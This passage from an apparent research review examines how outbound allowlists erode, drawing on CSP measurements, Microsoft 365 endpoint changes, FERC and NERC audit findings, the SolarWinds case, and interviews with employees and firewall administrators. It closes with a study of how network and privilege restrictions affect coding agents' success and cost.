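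Many sites gave up on restricting content. Of the 449 that tested a restriction on content without enforcing it, only 130, or 29%, ever enforced one. Among sites that had used CSP in some form for at least a year, 79 had stopped by the last month of the study. The researchers examined 63 sites that had enforced content restrictions for at least a month and then dropped them. They found violations on 15, and code from other companies was at least partly responsible on nine of these. Another 25 had allowlists that covered a growing number of outside companies, so the researchers suspect that upkeep became too much work.

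The study also measured permitted destinations that change hands, one of the four routes of erosion. Of 373 sites whose script lists included at least one named domain, 50 (13%) had at some point permitted a domain that an attacker could have abused. Some had expired or were never registered, some were typing errors, and some pointed to private network addresses, which an attacker on a visitor's local network could have taken over. For seven months, Experian's site permitted optmster.com, apparently a misspelling of a real service's domain.

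More recent work suggests that rewriting pages to suit a strict policy is still difficult. *Web Execution Bundles* (2025) cites an earlier finding that 86% of sites couldn't deploy CSP without allowing inline scripts, because JavaScript on their pages kept adding them. This has more to do with how pages are built than with which hosts are permitted.

### How far the comparison goes

CSP most resembles an enterprise egress allowlist in how it is maintained. In both cases, someone has to list the hosts that other companies' software needs, and those companies can change their hosts at any time. People also notice a missing entry much sooner than an overly broad one. Domains on either kind of list can expire, and Airbnb's decision to permit every encrypted host is much like a firewall rule that allows port 443 to any destination.

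The 94.68% bypass rate does not carry over to egress allowlists, because the most common fault, permitting scripts written into the page, has no real equivalent in a firewall. The figures for unsafe hosts also measure a different risk. A host on a script allowlist is unsafe if it will return code an attacker chooses, whereas a host typically undermines an egress allowlist by accepting stolen data. A host can do either, both or neither. CSP can also limit where a page's forms send their data, but the bypass tests concerned scripts.

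GitHub could shorten its list because it also controlled the pages that depended on it. Most firewall administrators don't have that option. A company that buys a reporting tool can't move the tool's files to another host, which should make an enterprise's list harder to shorten. But a site can drop CSP by removing one line from its responses, and visitors will see no difference. A business that handles payment cards would fail its PCI DSS assessment if it stopped restricting outbound traffic from its card systems. Regulated companies therefore probably abandon egress restrictions outright less often than websites abandon CSP, although they could keep the restrictions in name and permit nearly everything.

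### Changes that a supplier imposes

Some allowlists grow because of changes outside the organisation. Microsoft 365 needs connections to a long list of host names and IP addresses, which Microsoft publishes so that customers can permit them. Microsoft usually announces changes near the end of each month. It aims to give customers 30 days' notice before a new address or host name carries traffic, but sometimes gives less for operational, support or security reasons. If customers don't keep up, users may be blocked or the service may run slowly.

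A monthly schedule means up to 12 planned rounds of changes a year, plus any urgent ones. A company that reviews its firewall every six months, the minimum under PCI DSS, could go through six rounds between reviews. If its approval process takes longer than 30 days, it will add some entries late even when Microsoft gives full notice.

Customers can automate the work with a feed that Microsoft provides for network equipment. This prevents most of the breakage, but if the firewall applies each update without review, Microsoft is in effect editing the customer's egress policy. Nobody at the company requests the new entries or checks whether they are too broad. That may well be reasonable for a service that the company already trusts with its email.

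Microsoft says the feed omits outbound connections from a customer's own servers, along with some uncommon situations. An administrator who applies the whole feed may therefore still get tickets about Microsoft products.

In April 2023, Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Apps and Services Switching to 'Cloud.Microsoft' Domain Name* reported a larger reorganisation, in which Microsoft 365 applications would move to addresses under a new domain, cloud.microsoft. An administrator could permit each new host name as it appeared or permit the whole domain with one wildcard.

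In September 2025, Microsoft's *Action Required* (2025) gave customers of Intune, its device-management service, until 2 December to permit additional address ranges. They had about 12 weeks, far more than the usual 30 days. The notice also told them not to remove the existing ranges, so an administrator who followed it would have ended up with a longer list and would have had to check later whether any old entries had become unnecessary.

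Deleting allowlist entries can be risky even when Microsoft's change records list them as removed. In a 2018 forum thread, *Migrating to the new web services based publishing for Office 365*, a customer asked about an IP address that appeared several times in those records. According to the reply, one of the removals had only deleted a duplicate, the address was still in use under another entry, and none of the listed changes was a reason to remove it from a firewall.

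## What auditors and regulators have found

A researcher who obtains a company's firewall rules usually can't tell which connections the company needs. An auditor is more likely to find out, because she can demand the written policy, read the rules the firewall is running, and ask staff to explain any difference. Most organisations keep audit results private, but regulators of the North American power grid publish some of their findings.

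### The rule for electric utilities

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces security standards for companies that run the grid. The standards become legally binding once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a US regulator, approves them. One of them, CIP-005, covers the electronic border around networks that contain important control systems. Part 1.3 of its first requirement says a company must set permissions for inbound and outbound traffic at that border, give a reason for them, and deny all other traffic by default. It sets no end date or review interval for these permissions, whereas NIST asks for an exception's duration and PCI DSS asks for a review every six months.

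CIP-005 applies to systems whose failure would have a medium or high impact on the grid. Low-impact systems come under a simpler requirement in another standard, CIP-003, which also limits traffic in both directions to what is necessary. ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that monitor compliance for NERC, gives an example in *The Lighthouse* of an adequate reason for allowing traffic under that requirement. A company that writes "Port 20000 is DNP3" has only named the protocol. It also has to explain that it uses DNP3 to communicate with the historian, a database of past readings, at the control centre. A later reviewer can then check whether the historian still exists and delete the allowlist entry if it doesn't.

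Auditors check more than these written reasons. The Midwest Reliability Organization, another regional body, asks for firewalls' full configuration files, according to its *Defining electronic access points and related inbound outbound access permissions*. FERC's auditors also interview staff, watch them work and inspect equipment, though they check only a sample for some requirements. Older evidence may be gone by the time auditors arrive. ReliabilityFirst notes that companies must keep evidence for low-impact systems for three years, while an audit period can be six.

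### What FERC's auditors found

FERC has led audits every year since fiscal year 2016, and its staff publish the lessons without naming the companies. FERC's *2017 Report on CIP V5 Audits* (2017) found that companies generally maintained their firewall rules appropriately, but that some rules allowed traffic from any source or to any destination. The staff warned that such rules could help someone exfiltrate data.

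The auditors also found equipment connected to an outside network without going through an approved access point. Staff had usually made these connections for troubleshooting or maintenance and left them in place afterward. This is the clearest example in FERC's reports of a temporary exemption becoming permanent. A reviewer who read only the firewall rules would have missed these connections, so FERC recommended regular physical inspections.

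The 2017 audits offer only mixed support for Snook's idea of practical drift, in which working habits gradually separate from written procedures. The auditors found differences between the two across security practices in general, but sometimes staff were taking undocumented extra steps, so a difference did not always mean that security had weakened.

FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2019) reports that companies generally had specific business reasons for the access they permitted and denied the rest by default. The auditors found overly permissive address ranges only "in a minority of instances". Some ranges included more addresses than the company had relevant machines. In other cases, a machine's address fell within a range whose access rights were not designed for that machine.

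These two faults can easily combine. Suppose a company has 12 control servers that need to reach an outside partner, and an administrator saves time by allowing a block of 256 addresses. The other 244 addresses then have the same access. If a technician later assigns one of them to a new machine, that machine can reach the partner without anyone filing a request or editing the firewall.

FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2023), the next detailed account of outbound rules, is less favourable. Companies still generally restricted access, but some had no documented justification for the traffic they allowed, and some permitted wider ranges than their equipment required. Others failed to deny other unnecessary traffic by default, so they had no working default-deny policy for exceptions to erode.

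Some companies also let every type of Internet Control Message Protocol (ICMP) traffic through the borders of their main and backup control centres. Machines use ICMP for error messages and for tests such as ping, which checks whether another machine responds. In some cases, control equipment could ping an address on the internet. The staff worried about attacks that crash or flood a machine, but ping messages can also carry hidden data out of a network.

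The ICMP problem may have been there from the start. In 2017, FERC urged companies to treat all protocols with the same rigour, and its 2018 lessons recommended treating ICMP as a point of access. Administrators may see ICMP as a basic network function and never put it through the approval process. In that case the original policy had a gap, whereas erosion would mean that someone blocked the traffic and later allowed it. FERC doesn't report which happened.

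As a remedy, FERC suggested checking the configuration of these access points every quarter, twice as often as PCI DSS requires. But FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) describes a company that hired a contractor to make sure all its firewall rules were current and necessary. The contractor didn't do the work, and the company had no controls to catch the omission. Unnecessary inbound and outbound access stayed open until a delayed follow-up. The case involved low-impact systems, which are subject to lighter rules.

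FERC's list of past lessons includes overly broad or unjustified firewall rules in 2017, 2019 and 2023, and the contractor's missed review adds another case in 2025. The problem therefore persists in at least part of the industry. FERC audits several companies a year and doesn't name them, so these findings don't show that any one company's rules got worse.

### How long faults lasted, and why

Penalty records contain dates and causes that FERC's summaries usually leave out. *Unidentified Registered Entity 1 (NPCC_URE1), FERC Docket No. NP20-3-000*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, describes a case filed on 31 October 2019. A company had not identified why it permitted certain inbound and outbound access. The violation lasted just over 23 months, from 1 July 2016 until 6 June 2018, when the company identified the reasons and updated its firewall.

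The stated causes were a lack of regular review and too much reliance on the one person responsible for reviewing the firewall rules. The regional regulator rated the risk as moderate because other rules still restricted traffic into and out of the protected network. The case is direct evidence for the part of the erosion theory that says unexplained rules can remain in force for a long time when no routine forces a decision about them.

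The 23 months probably run from the day the standard took effect, not the day the rules were written. In a summary of another case, NERC (2019) also dated a violation from 1 July 2016 and explained that version 5 of the CIP standards took effect that day. An administrator could have written the first company's rules years earlier, when the facts behind them were still easy to establish.

The same summary better documents how long a permission lasted in another case, although that case concerns inbound access. Someone granted improper access to important machines on 19 October 2016, and the company finished removing it on 3 November 2017, just over a year later. Staff found the permission while checking whether a known fault existed elsewhere. NERC listed insufficient verification of the configuration among the causes. The access was improper from the start, so a better approval check might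 have prevented the fault, while a regular review could only have ended it sooner.

In July 2010, NERC (2010) published a case in which a company paid $8,000 because its firewall did not properly restrict two outbound circuits. Part of the problem was a cabling error that had connected servers for critical equipment to an outbound node. The company had to correct the firewall rules and reconnect the circuits through the proper border firewall. According to White & Case's *NERC Case Notes*, there was no public information about how long the problem lasted.

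In another penalty notice, NERC describes a company that allowed ICMP traffic in and out of its protected network without documenting why. FERC's auditors later reported the same fault at several companies.

A rule with no documented reason is a less serious finding than an unnecessary opening, because the company may need the connection. But the missing reason makes the rule harder to delete later.

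### What the violation counts can support

FERC counted 32 violations of CIP-005's first requirement filed between 2017 and 2021, and said they had trended downward. The count combines inbound and outbound traffic, so the decline doesn't show whether companies got better at controlling outbound traffic. The yearly figures in the accompanying chart also need some caution, because its legend names the wrong standard.

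A larger difficulty is that filings can come years after the violations. The company with the 23-month violation was out of compliance from 2016, but its case was filed in late 2019. A fall in filings up to 2021 could therefore reflect improvements companies made several years earlier. It could also reflect fewer inspections or changes in how regulators handled minor faults. To calculate a failure rate, we would need to know how many firewalls regulators examined each year.

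Audit reports are even less useful for estimating how common erosion is. Auditors often choose whom to examine based on risk, and reports on lessons learned concentrate on what went wrong. FERC's phrases "generally" and "in a minority of instances" show that many companies passed, but they could describe a failure rate of 5% or 40%.

Utilities may also find default-deny easier than most organisations do. A control system usually exchanges data with a few known partners, while an office network has to support hundreds of outside services that change without warning. The control system's operator can also be fined for a rule it can't justify. Judging by the good results at utilities, keeping a justified list is possible under these conditions, but the failures show that a legal duty to give reasons doesn't guarantee anyone will keep reviewing them.

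### Whether US agencies could block outbound traffic

In late 2020, investigators discovered that attackers had put malicious code into Orion, a network-management program from SolarWinds. Nearly 18,000 organisations were potentially exposed, but the attackers broke into far fewer. The code contacted a server the attackers controlled, so blocking that outbound connection could have stopped the attack at that stage.

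Senator Ron Wyden questioned the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) about the SolarWinds Orion compromise in February 2021, according to Route Fifty's *CISA lacks insights into agency network defenses* (2021). In a reply dated 3 June and signed by acting director Brandon Wales, CISA (2021) agreed with federal guidance that firewalls should deny all traffic except what an organisation needs. It also agreed that a firewall blocking all outgoing internet connections from the Orion servers would have neutralised the malware. CISA had seen this configuration block the connection attempts on some victims' networks, where the attackers got no further.

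CISA's admission is good evidence that the control can work, partly because it was awkward for the agency. Wyden had also asked why CISA's own monitoring system, EINSTEIN, missed the attack. Unlike a default-deny firewall, EINSTEIN depended on known signs of malicious traffic, and CISA explained that no defender yet had any for this campaign.

CISA was more doubtful, writing that such a block wouldn't work against all types of intrusion and "may not be feasible given operational requirements for some agencies". It didn't name the agencies or describe their requirements. The feasibility objection looks weak for Orion itself, because SolarWinds' chief executive had told Wyden's office that Orion servers had no need to contact unknown servers and gained only limited functions from contacting solarwinds.com. It is more plausible for an agency's servers as a whole, since many run software that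 depends on outside services.

An allowlist with solarwinds.com as its only entry should also have blocked connections to the attackers' server, which used a different domain. It would not have stopped an agency from downloading the infected update from SolarWinds. The attackers also took email from victims' Microsoft cloud accounts. Once they could sign in from elsewhere, the stolen data would not necessarily have passed through the agency's firewall.

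Wyden also asked whether CISA had the authority to make agencies block outgoing connections from their servers unless there was an operational need. CISA described its power to issue binding directives but said that ordering specific configurations on a broad scale would be impractical because each agency's needs were different. It had, however, ordered narrower measures in an emergency. *Emergency Directive 21-01* required affected agencies to disconnect or power down certain versions of Orion immediately and to block traffic to and from hosts where the software had been installed.

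The two positions are compatible. An agency can disconnect one product without knowing much about the rest of its network, and it can do without that product for a while. A permanent allowlist has to keep hundreds of ordinary services running, and only the agency's own staff can find out what those services need. A central order could make agencies switch on default-deny, but local administrators would still decide the exceptions.

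CISA didn't report how many agencies already blocked outbound traffic, or whether any had blocked it and later relaxed the rules. When Wyden asked what percentage of agencies had segmented their internal networks, a related protection that CISA had long recommended, CISA replied that it had no data. According to Route Fifty, agencies apparently didn't have to include this information in the security reports they must file by law.

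## What staff and administrators report

CISA told Senator Wyden that blocking outbound traffic had protected some networks, but did not describe what it was like to run those networks. FERC's published lessons also include little about the people whose connections the rules blocked. Researchers have interviewed employees and administrators about other controls, such as file filters, door locks and firewalls in general, but few seem to have asked specifically about outbound allowlists. Because interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, they are better evidence of why people ask for exceptions or get around the rules than of how often they do.

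### What employees do when security gets in the way

In *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (2014), Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse analysed interviews with 118 employees of one large multinational. The interviewees worked in the US or the UK, in jobs ranging from customer service to network maintenance, and none was above middle management. Each interview lasted about 50 minutes. The researchers counted how many people raised each problem.

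| What employees reported | Number out of 118 |
|---|---|
| Security mechanisms had blocked their main task | 53 |
| Following the security rules had slowed their main task | 47 |
| They had responded to blocks with practices the company didn't prescribe | 43 |
| They had devised their own solutions because IT support or access set-up was slow | 38 |
| Staff had used a colleague's account to get access sooner | 13 |
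| They had kept local copies of files because of trouble with the remote connection | 12 |

One employee had learned from others to ask outside senders to change a file's extension so the company's filter would let it in. Another carried two company laptops, one locked down and one on which he could install software. A third described a new colleague who used other people's logins while he waited about four months for his own access to the team's systems, and who was about to leave by the time it came through.

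Carelessness explains little of this. All 118 interviewees understood that the information they handled was sensitive, and 108 said they took steps to protect it. Kirlappos and colleagues use "shadow security" to mean the workarounds that such people create when they think they can't follow the official policy. For example, an employee without an encrypted memory stick moved files on an ordinary one and then deleted them, while admitting that this "isn't perfect".

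The counts are not rates for employees in general, because everyone interviewed worked for the same company and had volunteered in response to its newsletter, which may have attracted people with grievances. But the interviewers did not encourage anyone to admit breaking rules, so some people who never mentioned a workaround may have used one.

None of these examples involves an outbound connection that an allowlist blocked. A firewall enforces its rules directly, whereas employees can ignore a policy against writing down passwords. Kirlappos and colleagues accept that a technical control the company refuses to change may prevent workarounds but cause resentment among staff. However, the filter on incoming files was also a technical control, and staff got past it by renaming the file.

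### Asking for a blocked site

Some requests to unblock websites in England's National Health Service (NHS) come from its national body, NHS England. Its *Essential sites* page lists health and education websites and software that NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services, are "encouraged not to block". Staff can suggest additions, and library staff can use a template letter to send the list to their trust's IT or network team. NHS England last reviewed the page in January 2024.

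The list saves librarians at each trust from arguing for the same sites separately. A trust that uses it could also permit sites that nobody there has requested, much as a company does when it applies Microsoft's feed automatically. But NHS England can only encourage trusts to use the list, so a trust's IT team can still refuse.

Blocked sites seem to have been a familiar complaint in the NHS for years. Ebenezer's doctoral thesis, *"Access denied"?* (2017), examines barriers to finding and sharing professional information online, using interviews and documents from three trusts. *Access denied?*, a conference abstract from the same research, reports 40 interviews, with library staff and IT managers among the interviewees. The thesis is about access to published information. A web filter that blocks selected sites is much looser than a default-deny allowlist, so if staff at these trusts had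 trouble reaching professional websites through a filter, an allowlist would probably have caused them more.

### When traffic moves elsewhere

Shadow IT, the use of tools, accounts or connections without the organisation's approval, can defeat an allowlist without any change to its entries. Suppose a company blocks the file-transfer site that a designer uses to send drafts to a client. She could connect her laptop to the internet through her phone, bypassing the company's firewall. She could send the files from home, unless the company forces the laptop's traffic through its own network. Or she could share them from a personal account on a cloud storage service already on the list.

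Each of these looks like success to the security team, because the firewall refuses fewer connections, the designer stops filing tickets, and the list stays short. A decline in requests after the first few months may mean that the list now covers what people need, but it may also mean that they have stopped asking. Kirlappos and colleagues found some signs of discouragement at the company they studied. Eight people said the security problems they had reported seemed to go unnoticed, and another 13 saw no attempt to improve matters.

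Firewall logs measure use directly, but they include only the traffic that reaches the firewall. If a company blocks an AI chatbot, the log will show who tried to open it on a work computer, but not who used it on a phone instead. Surveys can cover phone use, but some respondents will conceal what they do and others will misremember it. A convincing study would compare confidential interviews with records from the laptops, which can show what networks they joined. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for an organisation that imposed an outbound allowlist.

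The type of workaround also affects the risk. A designer who sends drafts over her phone exposes only those drafts. If she instead persuades an administrator to allow the file-transfer site for every machine, malware on a payment server can reach that site too. A company might therefore be safer with some shadow IT on laptops than with an allowlist broad enough to make shadow IT unnecessary, although it would know less about where its files were going.

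### Which mistakes administrators hear about

Administrators quickly learn about a rule that is too strict, because colleagues complain. Voronkov, Lindskog and Martucci (2015), in *Challenges in Managing Firewalls*, interviewed six firewall administrators at universities, research institutes and one company. All six had found mistakes in their configurations, most commonly overly strict rules, which they usually found and fixed fairly quickly. Two administrators had dealt with overly permissive rules, which they found during a scheduled manual check or because a colleague happened to notice.

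This difference could make a policy broader even if administrators didn't prefer broad rules. Suppose that each year they make ten mistakes that block too much and ten that allow too much. Complaints lead them to correct all ten of the first kind within days, but an annual check finds half of the second kind, so the policy ends the year with five unintended openings.

Other answers in the pilot study are evidence against rapid erosion. Five of the six administrators spent two hours a week or less on their firewalls, whose policies were old and hardly changed. The sixth, at the company, spent nine hours a week, which Voronkov and colleagues attribute to his working alone. But he was also the only one at a business, where requests may be more frequent. The other policies could be stable because requests become rare once a list covers most needs, or because nobody looks for old rules to delete.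 Voronkov and colleagues don't say whether any of these firewalls restricted outbound web traffic.

When the interviewers asked why he didn't use software to check his rules, one administrator called it too expensive and added, "to be honest, we do not know the costs of configuration mistakes".

Six people are too few to establish how common any of this is. The same group later surveyed 300 people who worked or had worked with firewalls, but asked whether they preferred typed commands or graphical screens (Voronkov, Martucci and Lindskog, 2019, *System Administrators Prefer Command Line Interfaces, Don't They?*). A survey of similar size could ask how many exception requests administrators receive and how often they delete the resulting rules.

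### How a repair becomes too broad

How administrators diagnose a blocked connection can also affect how much they permit. In *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?*, Xu and colleagues (2017) examined what administrators did after software refused someone access. They studied 486 real cases, according to a later paper, *From Paranoia to Compliance* (Busch, Klostermeyer and colleagues, 2026). Xu and colleagues found that many security mistakes came from trial and error, which they blamed partly on error messages that gave administrators too little information.

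For example, an administrator might permit a vendor's host name to get a blocked program working. The program still fails because it also downloads files from a content delivery network, a service that stores copies of other companies' files on machines around the world. She permits that network's domain too, but another connection fails. She then permits every destination on port 443. The program works, so she stops, without knowing whether a much narrower rule would have been enough. This is more likely when the firewall silently discards packets than when it records the refused destination in a log she can easily search.

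The 486 cases concern access control in general, and people are more likely to post a problem online when they can't solve it easily, so we can't use the cases to estimate what share of firewall exceptions are too broad. The cases do suggest an explanation for overly broad exceptions that doesn't depend on administrators being lazy or indifferent to security.

Busch and colleagues also analysed 316 posts about hardening (configuring computers to resist attack) written from 2017 to 2023 on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. People mostly wrote because they feared an attack or had to comply with a rule, and some applied official recommendations without clearly understanding their effects. An administrator who turns on default-deny only because a checklist requires it will struggle to judge which exceptions are safe.

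Tufin, which sells firewall policy software, reported a much higher rate of mistakes. In its 2011 survey, nearly 85% of network administrators said that half of their rule changes needed fixing because they were configured incorrectly (eWeek, 2011). More than 20% knew of someone who had cheated on a firewall audit, for reasons that included lack of time. These answers are old and self-reported, and the vendor had an interest in publishing them. The second figure also isn't the share of administrators who cheat, because several respondents may have been thinking of the same colleague.

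### Administrators who refuse

Some administrators strongly resist exceptions, although the argument from incentives suggests that approvers will usually say yes. For *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management*, Bauer, Cranor and colleagues (2009) interviewed 13 people who managed access to files or buildings at two universities and three non-profit organisations. None of those who carried out the policies liked exceptions, and four tried to ban them. One file-server administrator, called Ralf in the paper, would make a private folder for two colleagues once, but he told them he didn't want to do it five times, because exceptions were hard to manage and easy to forget.

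Another administrator, David, refused to put any exceptions into the swipe-card system that opened his organisation's doors. Instead, the security guards kept a list of people they could let into certain rooms, and staff could add a name by filling out a form at the guard desk. Anyone who reviewed only the card system would have concluded that the organisation allowed no exceptions. The arrangement kept the normal policy simple and helped guards recognise unusual behaviour. A firewall team that exempts a machine instead of adding to its allowlist also keeps the list tidy, but nobody monitors what that machine sends.

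Ralf and David disliked exceptions largely because each one gave them more to keep track of. A firewall entry usually needs no further attention until someone reviews it, so firewall administrators probably have less reason to refuse exceptions. But they too fear being blamed. Most of the people who made access changes in the study kept the emails requesting them, in case something later went wrong.

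According to the same interviews, David sent managers a monthly list of who had access to what, but two recipients, Beth and Sara, checked the lists only once or twice a year. They occasionally found someone who shouldn't have had access. Six interviewees also said they hadn't been told about staff changes that should have altered someone's access. A firewall administrator has the same problem when a department stops using a tool and doesn't mention it.

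### One operator's reasons for a broad rule

First-hand accounts of outbound allowlists rarely seem to include how many requests followed or how long approval took. In one published design document, the author explains in detail why they gave up on narrow rules, but a single account from a home laboratory can't show what companies usually do.

Home-ops' *Egress Restriction Design Proposal* (2026) concerns a Kubernetes cluster that runs home automation, photo storage and other applications. Of the 51 policy files that used broad categories of destination, 50 allowed traffic to the whole internet, almost always on port 443, so an application that needed to reach one outside website could reach all of them.

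The operator tried to permit individual host names. But Kubernetes adds internal suffixes to some names when it looks them up, and Cilium, the networking software that enforces the rules, then failed to match those names. The rule looked correct, but the application stopped working. On 18 May 2026 the operator rolled back an entire set of network policies and concluded that the only acceptable test of a new policy was to use the applications in a real browser.

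Allowing traffic by IP address would have avoided the problem with names. The operator rejected this because Cloudflare and other providers change their addresses, and expected a "narrow allow that silently breaks on provider IP rotation". Software could have updated the addresses automatically, but none of the relevant providers published them in a format the cluster already used. The objection is weaker for a service such as Microsoft 365, because Microsoft publishes a feed of its addresses.

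The document also rejects a forward proxy because one person would have to maintain it and an error in its list could disconnect every application at once. The operator adds that some programs ignore proxy settings and would bypass the list. But in the proposed design, each application could connect only to the proxy, so those programs would stop working rather than bypass the list. That is still a good reason for a sole operator to avoid the change.

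The operator instead kept the broad rules, planned to narrow them for individual applications where this was practical, and set up alerts for unusual destinations. A false alarm wastes time but doesn't break an application. However, an intruder can send data out once before an alert arrives. The current version of the alerts compares each destination with those of the previous 24 hours, so a server that malware contacts continually would presumably stop looking new after a day.

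The theory of erosion relies heavily on people within a company facing different harms and benefits. That difference can't explain this case, because the same operator had to repair the applications and would have suffered from a breach. The operator still preferred the broad rule because breakage was likely and immediate, while a breach was only possible. Making narrow rules reliable might therefore do more to keep allowlists narrow than aligning an administrator's incentives with the organisation's.

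The applications didn't need unlimited access either. About 70% of the policy files belonged to applications with a known set of destinations, and the cluster's legitimate destinations fell into roughly 25 to 30 families of host names. The list was broad from the beginning because the software couldn't reliably enforce a narrower one. Someone who saw only the final rules could easily mistake that breadth for the result of years of accumulated exceptions.

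### Why some machines manage with a short list

The clearest reports of strict blocking working well are CISA's account of the Orion servers and FERC's audits of electric utilities. Both concern machines that need few outside connections. Neither source includes a count of exception requests, so the only evidence that the restrictions caused little trouble is that they were still in place.

Even when each server needs only a short list, an organisation has to write many lists. According to SC Magazine, practitioners who commented on CISA's letter said such blocking would require a sprawl of individual firewall policies. A company with 500 servers and ten destinations for each would have 5,000 permissions to justify, even if many were duplicates. It could save work by giving all 500 servers one shared list, but then every server could reach destinations that only a few need.

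Vendors of cloud security products make much the same complaint as Tigera about changing addresses. *Egress URL Filtering* (Chander, 2023) adds that content delivery networks multiply the addresses that must be listed, and Infoblox says lists of permitted destinations are hard to keep current as cloud services change. Infoblox and Chander's employer, Valtix, both sell products they present as a solution, and neither gives figures for how often customers' lists break.

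The most important difference between machines is who chooses the destinations.

| | Fixed-purpose server | Staff laptop | Developer's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses destinations | The software's maker and an administrator | The person using it | The developer and the authors of the software packages |
| What creates a new need | An update or a change by a vendor | A search result or a client's link | A new package, tool or documentation site |
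| Other ways out | Usually few | A phone or home network | The same, plus code hosts that the work requires |

An administrator can run a server's usual jobs and record what it contacts, but this doesn't work for a lawyer's laptop because the lawyer doesn't know in advance which websites a case will require. The UK's Ministry of Justice takes the opposite approach to default-deny for its staff. Its *Web Browsing* guidance says that it tries by default "to allow access to as much as possible of the internet for all users". The ministry blocks some sites, such as those known to host malware, and monitors browsing. Managers can request detailed reports if someone's use seems unacceptable.

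Developers' machines are difficult for another reason. When a developer installs one software package, the installer may fetch several others, whose maintainers can each add a download from a new host. The developer may not know about that host until the installation fails. Allowing a few large package registries will cover much of this traffic, but those registries are shared destinations.

Some server applications, like a developer's machine, have no fixed set of destinations. In the home-ops cluster, these included a search tool, home-automation software and runners, programs that carry out build and test jobs. Runners execute whatever code a developer gives them, so their destinations can change with every job. The operator left internet access broad for all these applications and proposed adding a comment to each of their policies saying this was deliberate.

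## A controlled test of what restrictions cost coding agents

Researchers can measure how restrictions affect a coding agent by giving it the same task repeatedly and changing only the restrictions. An administrator can report that a firewall rule broke an application, but can't repeat the same month without the rule for comparison. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents under different restrictions. The researchers work at Accomplish AI, the company that funded the study, and have released their test software as Boundary-Bench.

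The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 jobs that an agent does by typing commands on a Linux machine, such as compiling a database program or setting up a web server. Each agent was a language model combined with a harness, the software that runs the model's commands and returns the results. Each agent attempted every task three times at each of three levels of restriction, for 9,612 trials in all.

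At the first level, the agent ran as root, the Linux administrator account, and could reach any destination. At the second, it ran as an ordinary user, still with open network access. The third level added an egress allowlist, made most of the file system read-only and limited the agent's privileges further. The researchers matched these rules to controls in NIST's SP 800-53, including the default-deny enhancement of SC-7, but didn't claim compliance.

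The allowlist had 205 domains, adapted from Anthropic's default for Claude Code on the web. A proxy answered requests for any other domain with a bare "403" error, and a firewall rule rejected traffic that did not go through the proxy. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions.

### What the agents lost

All 12 pairings completed fewer tasks and cost more to run at the strictest level. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and costs rose by 16% to 167%. The pairing with Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but the largest rise in cost. The pairing with Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in success rate, while its cost rose by only 21%.

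Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the strictest policy. Six required the agent to write to a part of the file system that was now read-only, and one needed a blocked website. Grok 4.5 spent $1.28 on these seven tasks per benchmark run without restrictions and $47.85 under the strictest policy. Excluding them, its cost rose by 68% rather than 167%.

The researchers showed that each of the other 82 tasks had at least one permitted solution. The table gives the average outcome on those tasks. Its last row totals the paper's cost figures for all 12 pairings.

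| On the 82 solvable tasks | Root, open network | Ordinary user, open network | Strictest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| Cost of one run through the tasks | $918 | $986 | $1,125 |

Restricted agents almost never gave up. They kept working until they ran out of time or produced something that failed the benchmark's check.

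Some of the benchmark's checks looked for a program only where root would have installed it, so they failed agents that had built a working copy elsewhere. The losses of 7.1 to 18.3 points on all 89 tasks slightly overstate the effect of the restrictions because they count those solutions as failures, whereas the success rates in the table appear to count them as successes.

Most of the loss came from 32 tasks whose official solutions no longer worked under the policy. Success on them dropped from 70.3% to 54.5%, while success on the other 50 dropped from 73.8% to 71.8%. A company could predict trouble before it switches on a policy by replaying working scripts under the policy and seeing which ones break.

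### How much of this the allowlist caused

Removing root access while leaving the whole internet reachable accounted for 5.6 of the 7.4 points agents lost on the solvable tasks. The allowlist, read-only files and extra privilege limits together lowered scores by another 1.8 points. Four pairings scored slightly higher at the strictest level than as ordinary users with an open network, which may be chance.

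An allowlist alone might lower scores by more than 1.8 points. If a task's usual solution needs both root access and a blocked host, agents may already fail it at the second level, and adding the allowlist then appears to have no effect on that task. The 1.8-point figure is more useful to a company whose agents already run as ordinary users, but it still includes the effect of read-only files.

Of the 32 broken solutions, six failed because of blocked hosts alone, 11 because of blocked hosts combined with limits on files or privileges, and 15 had no network problem.

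Spending followed a different pattern from success. About two-thirds of the extra dollars came at the strictest level, after agents had already lost root access. A few expensive models dominate that total, but when all pairings and tasks are weighted equally, about half of the added cost on the 32 affected tasks still came at that step. Timeouts were the only kind of failure that increased noticeably between the second and third levels. Both results are what we'd expect if agents spent their time looking for substitutes for things they could no longer download or install.

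In one statistics task, a blocked host added work but didn't cause the agents to fail. The task needed a package for the programming language R, and in 31 of 36 trials the proxy refused requests to R's main package archive. The agents tried other sites until they found the package in an operating-system repository on the allowlist, and their estimates were correct in all but two trials. Every trial still failed because the agents had installed the package in private folders where a new R session couldn't find it. With no restrictions, agents passed the task 88.9% of the time.

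The researchers also used GPT-5.6 Luna to run each of two tasks 100 times with restrictions and 100 times without. Under restrictions, the success rate stayed at about 84% on one task but fell from 90% to 29% on the other. The median cost roughly tripled on both. After reading all 200 transcripts from the restricted runs, the researchers attributed the extra cost almost entirely to workarounds, such as the agent building software from source when it couldn't install it normally. Both tasks' official solutions needed root access as well as blocked hosts, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the network restrictions either.

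### Twenty-one missing domains and one impossible task

According to the official solutions, 36 of the 89 tasks needed something from an outside host. Those tasks used 30 domains, only nine of which were on the allowlist. Davidovich and colleagues left out the other 21 so that the list wouldn't be tailored to the test.

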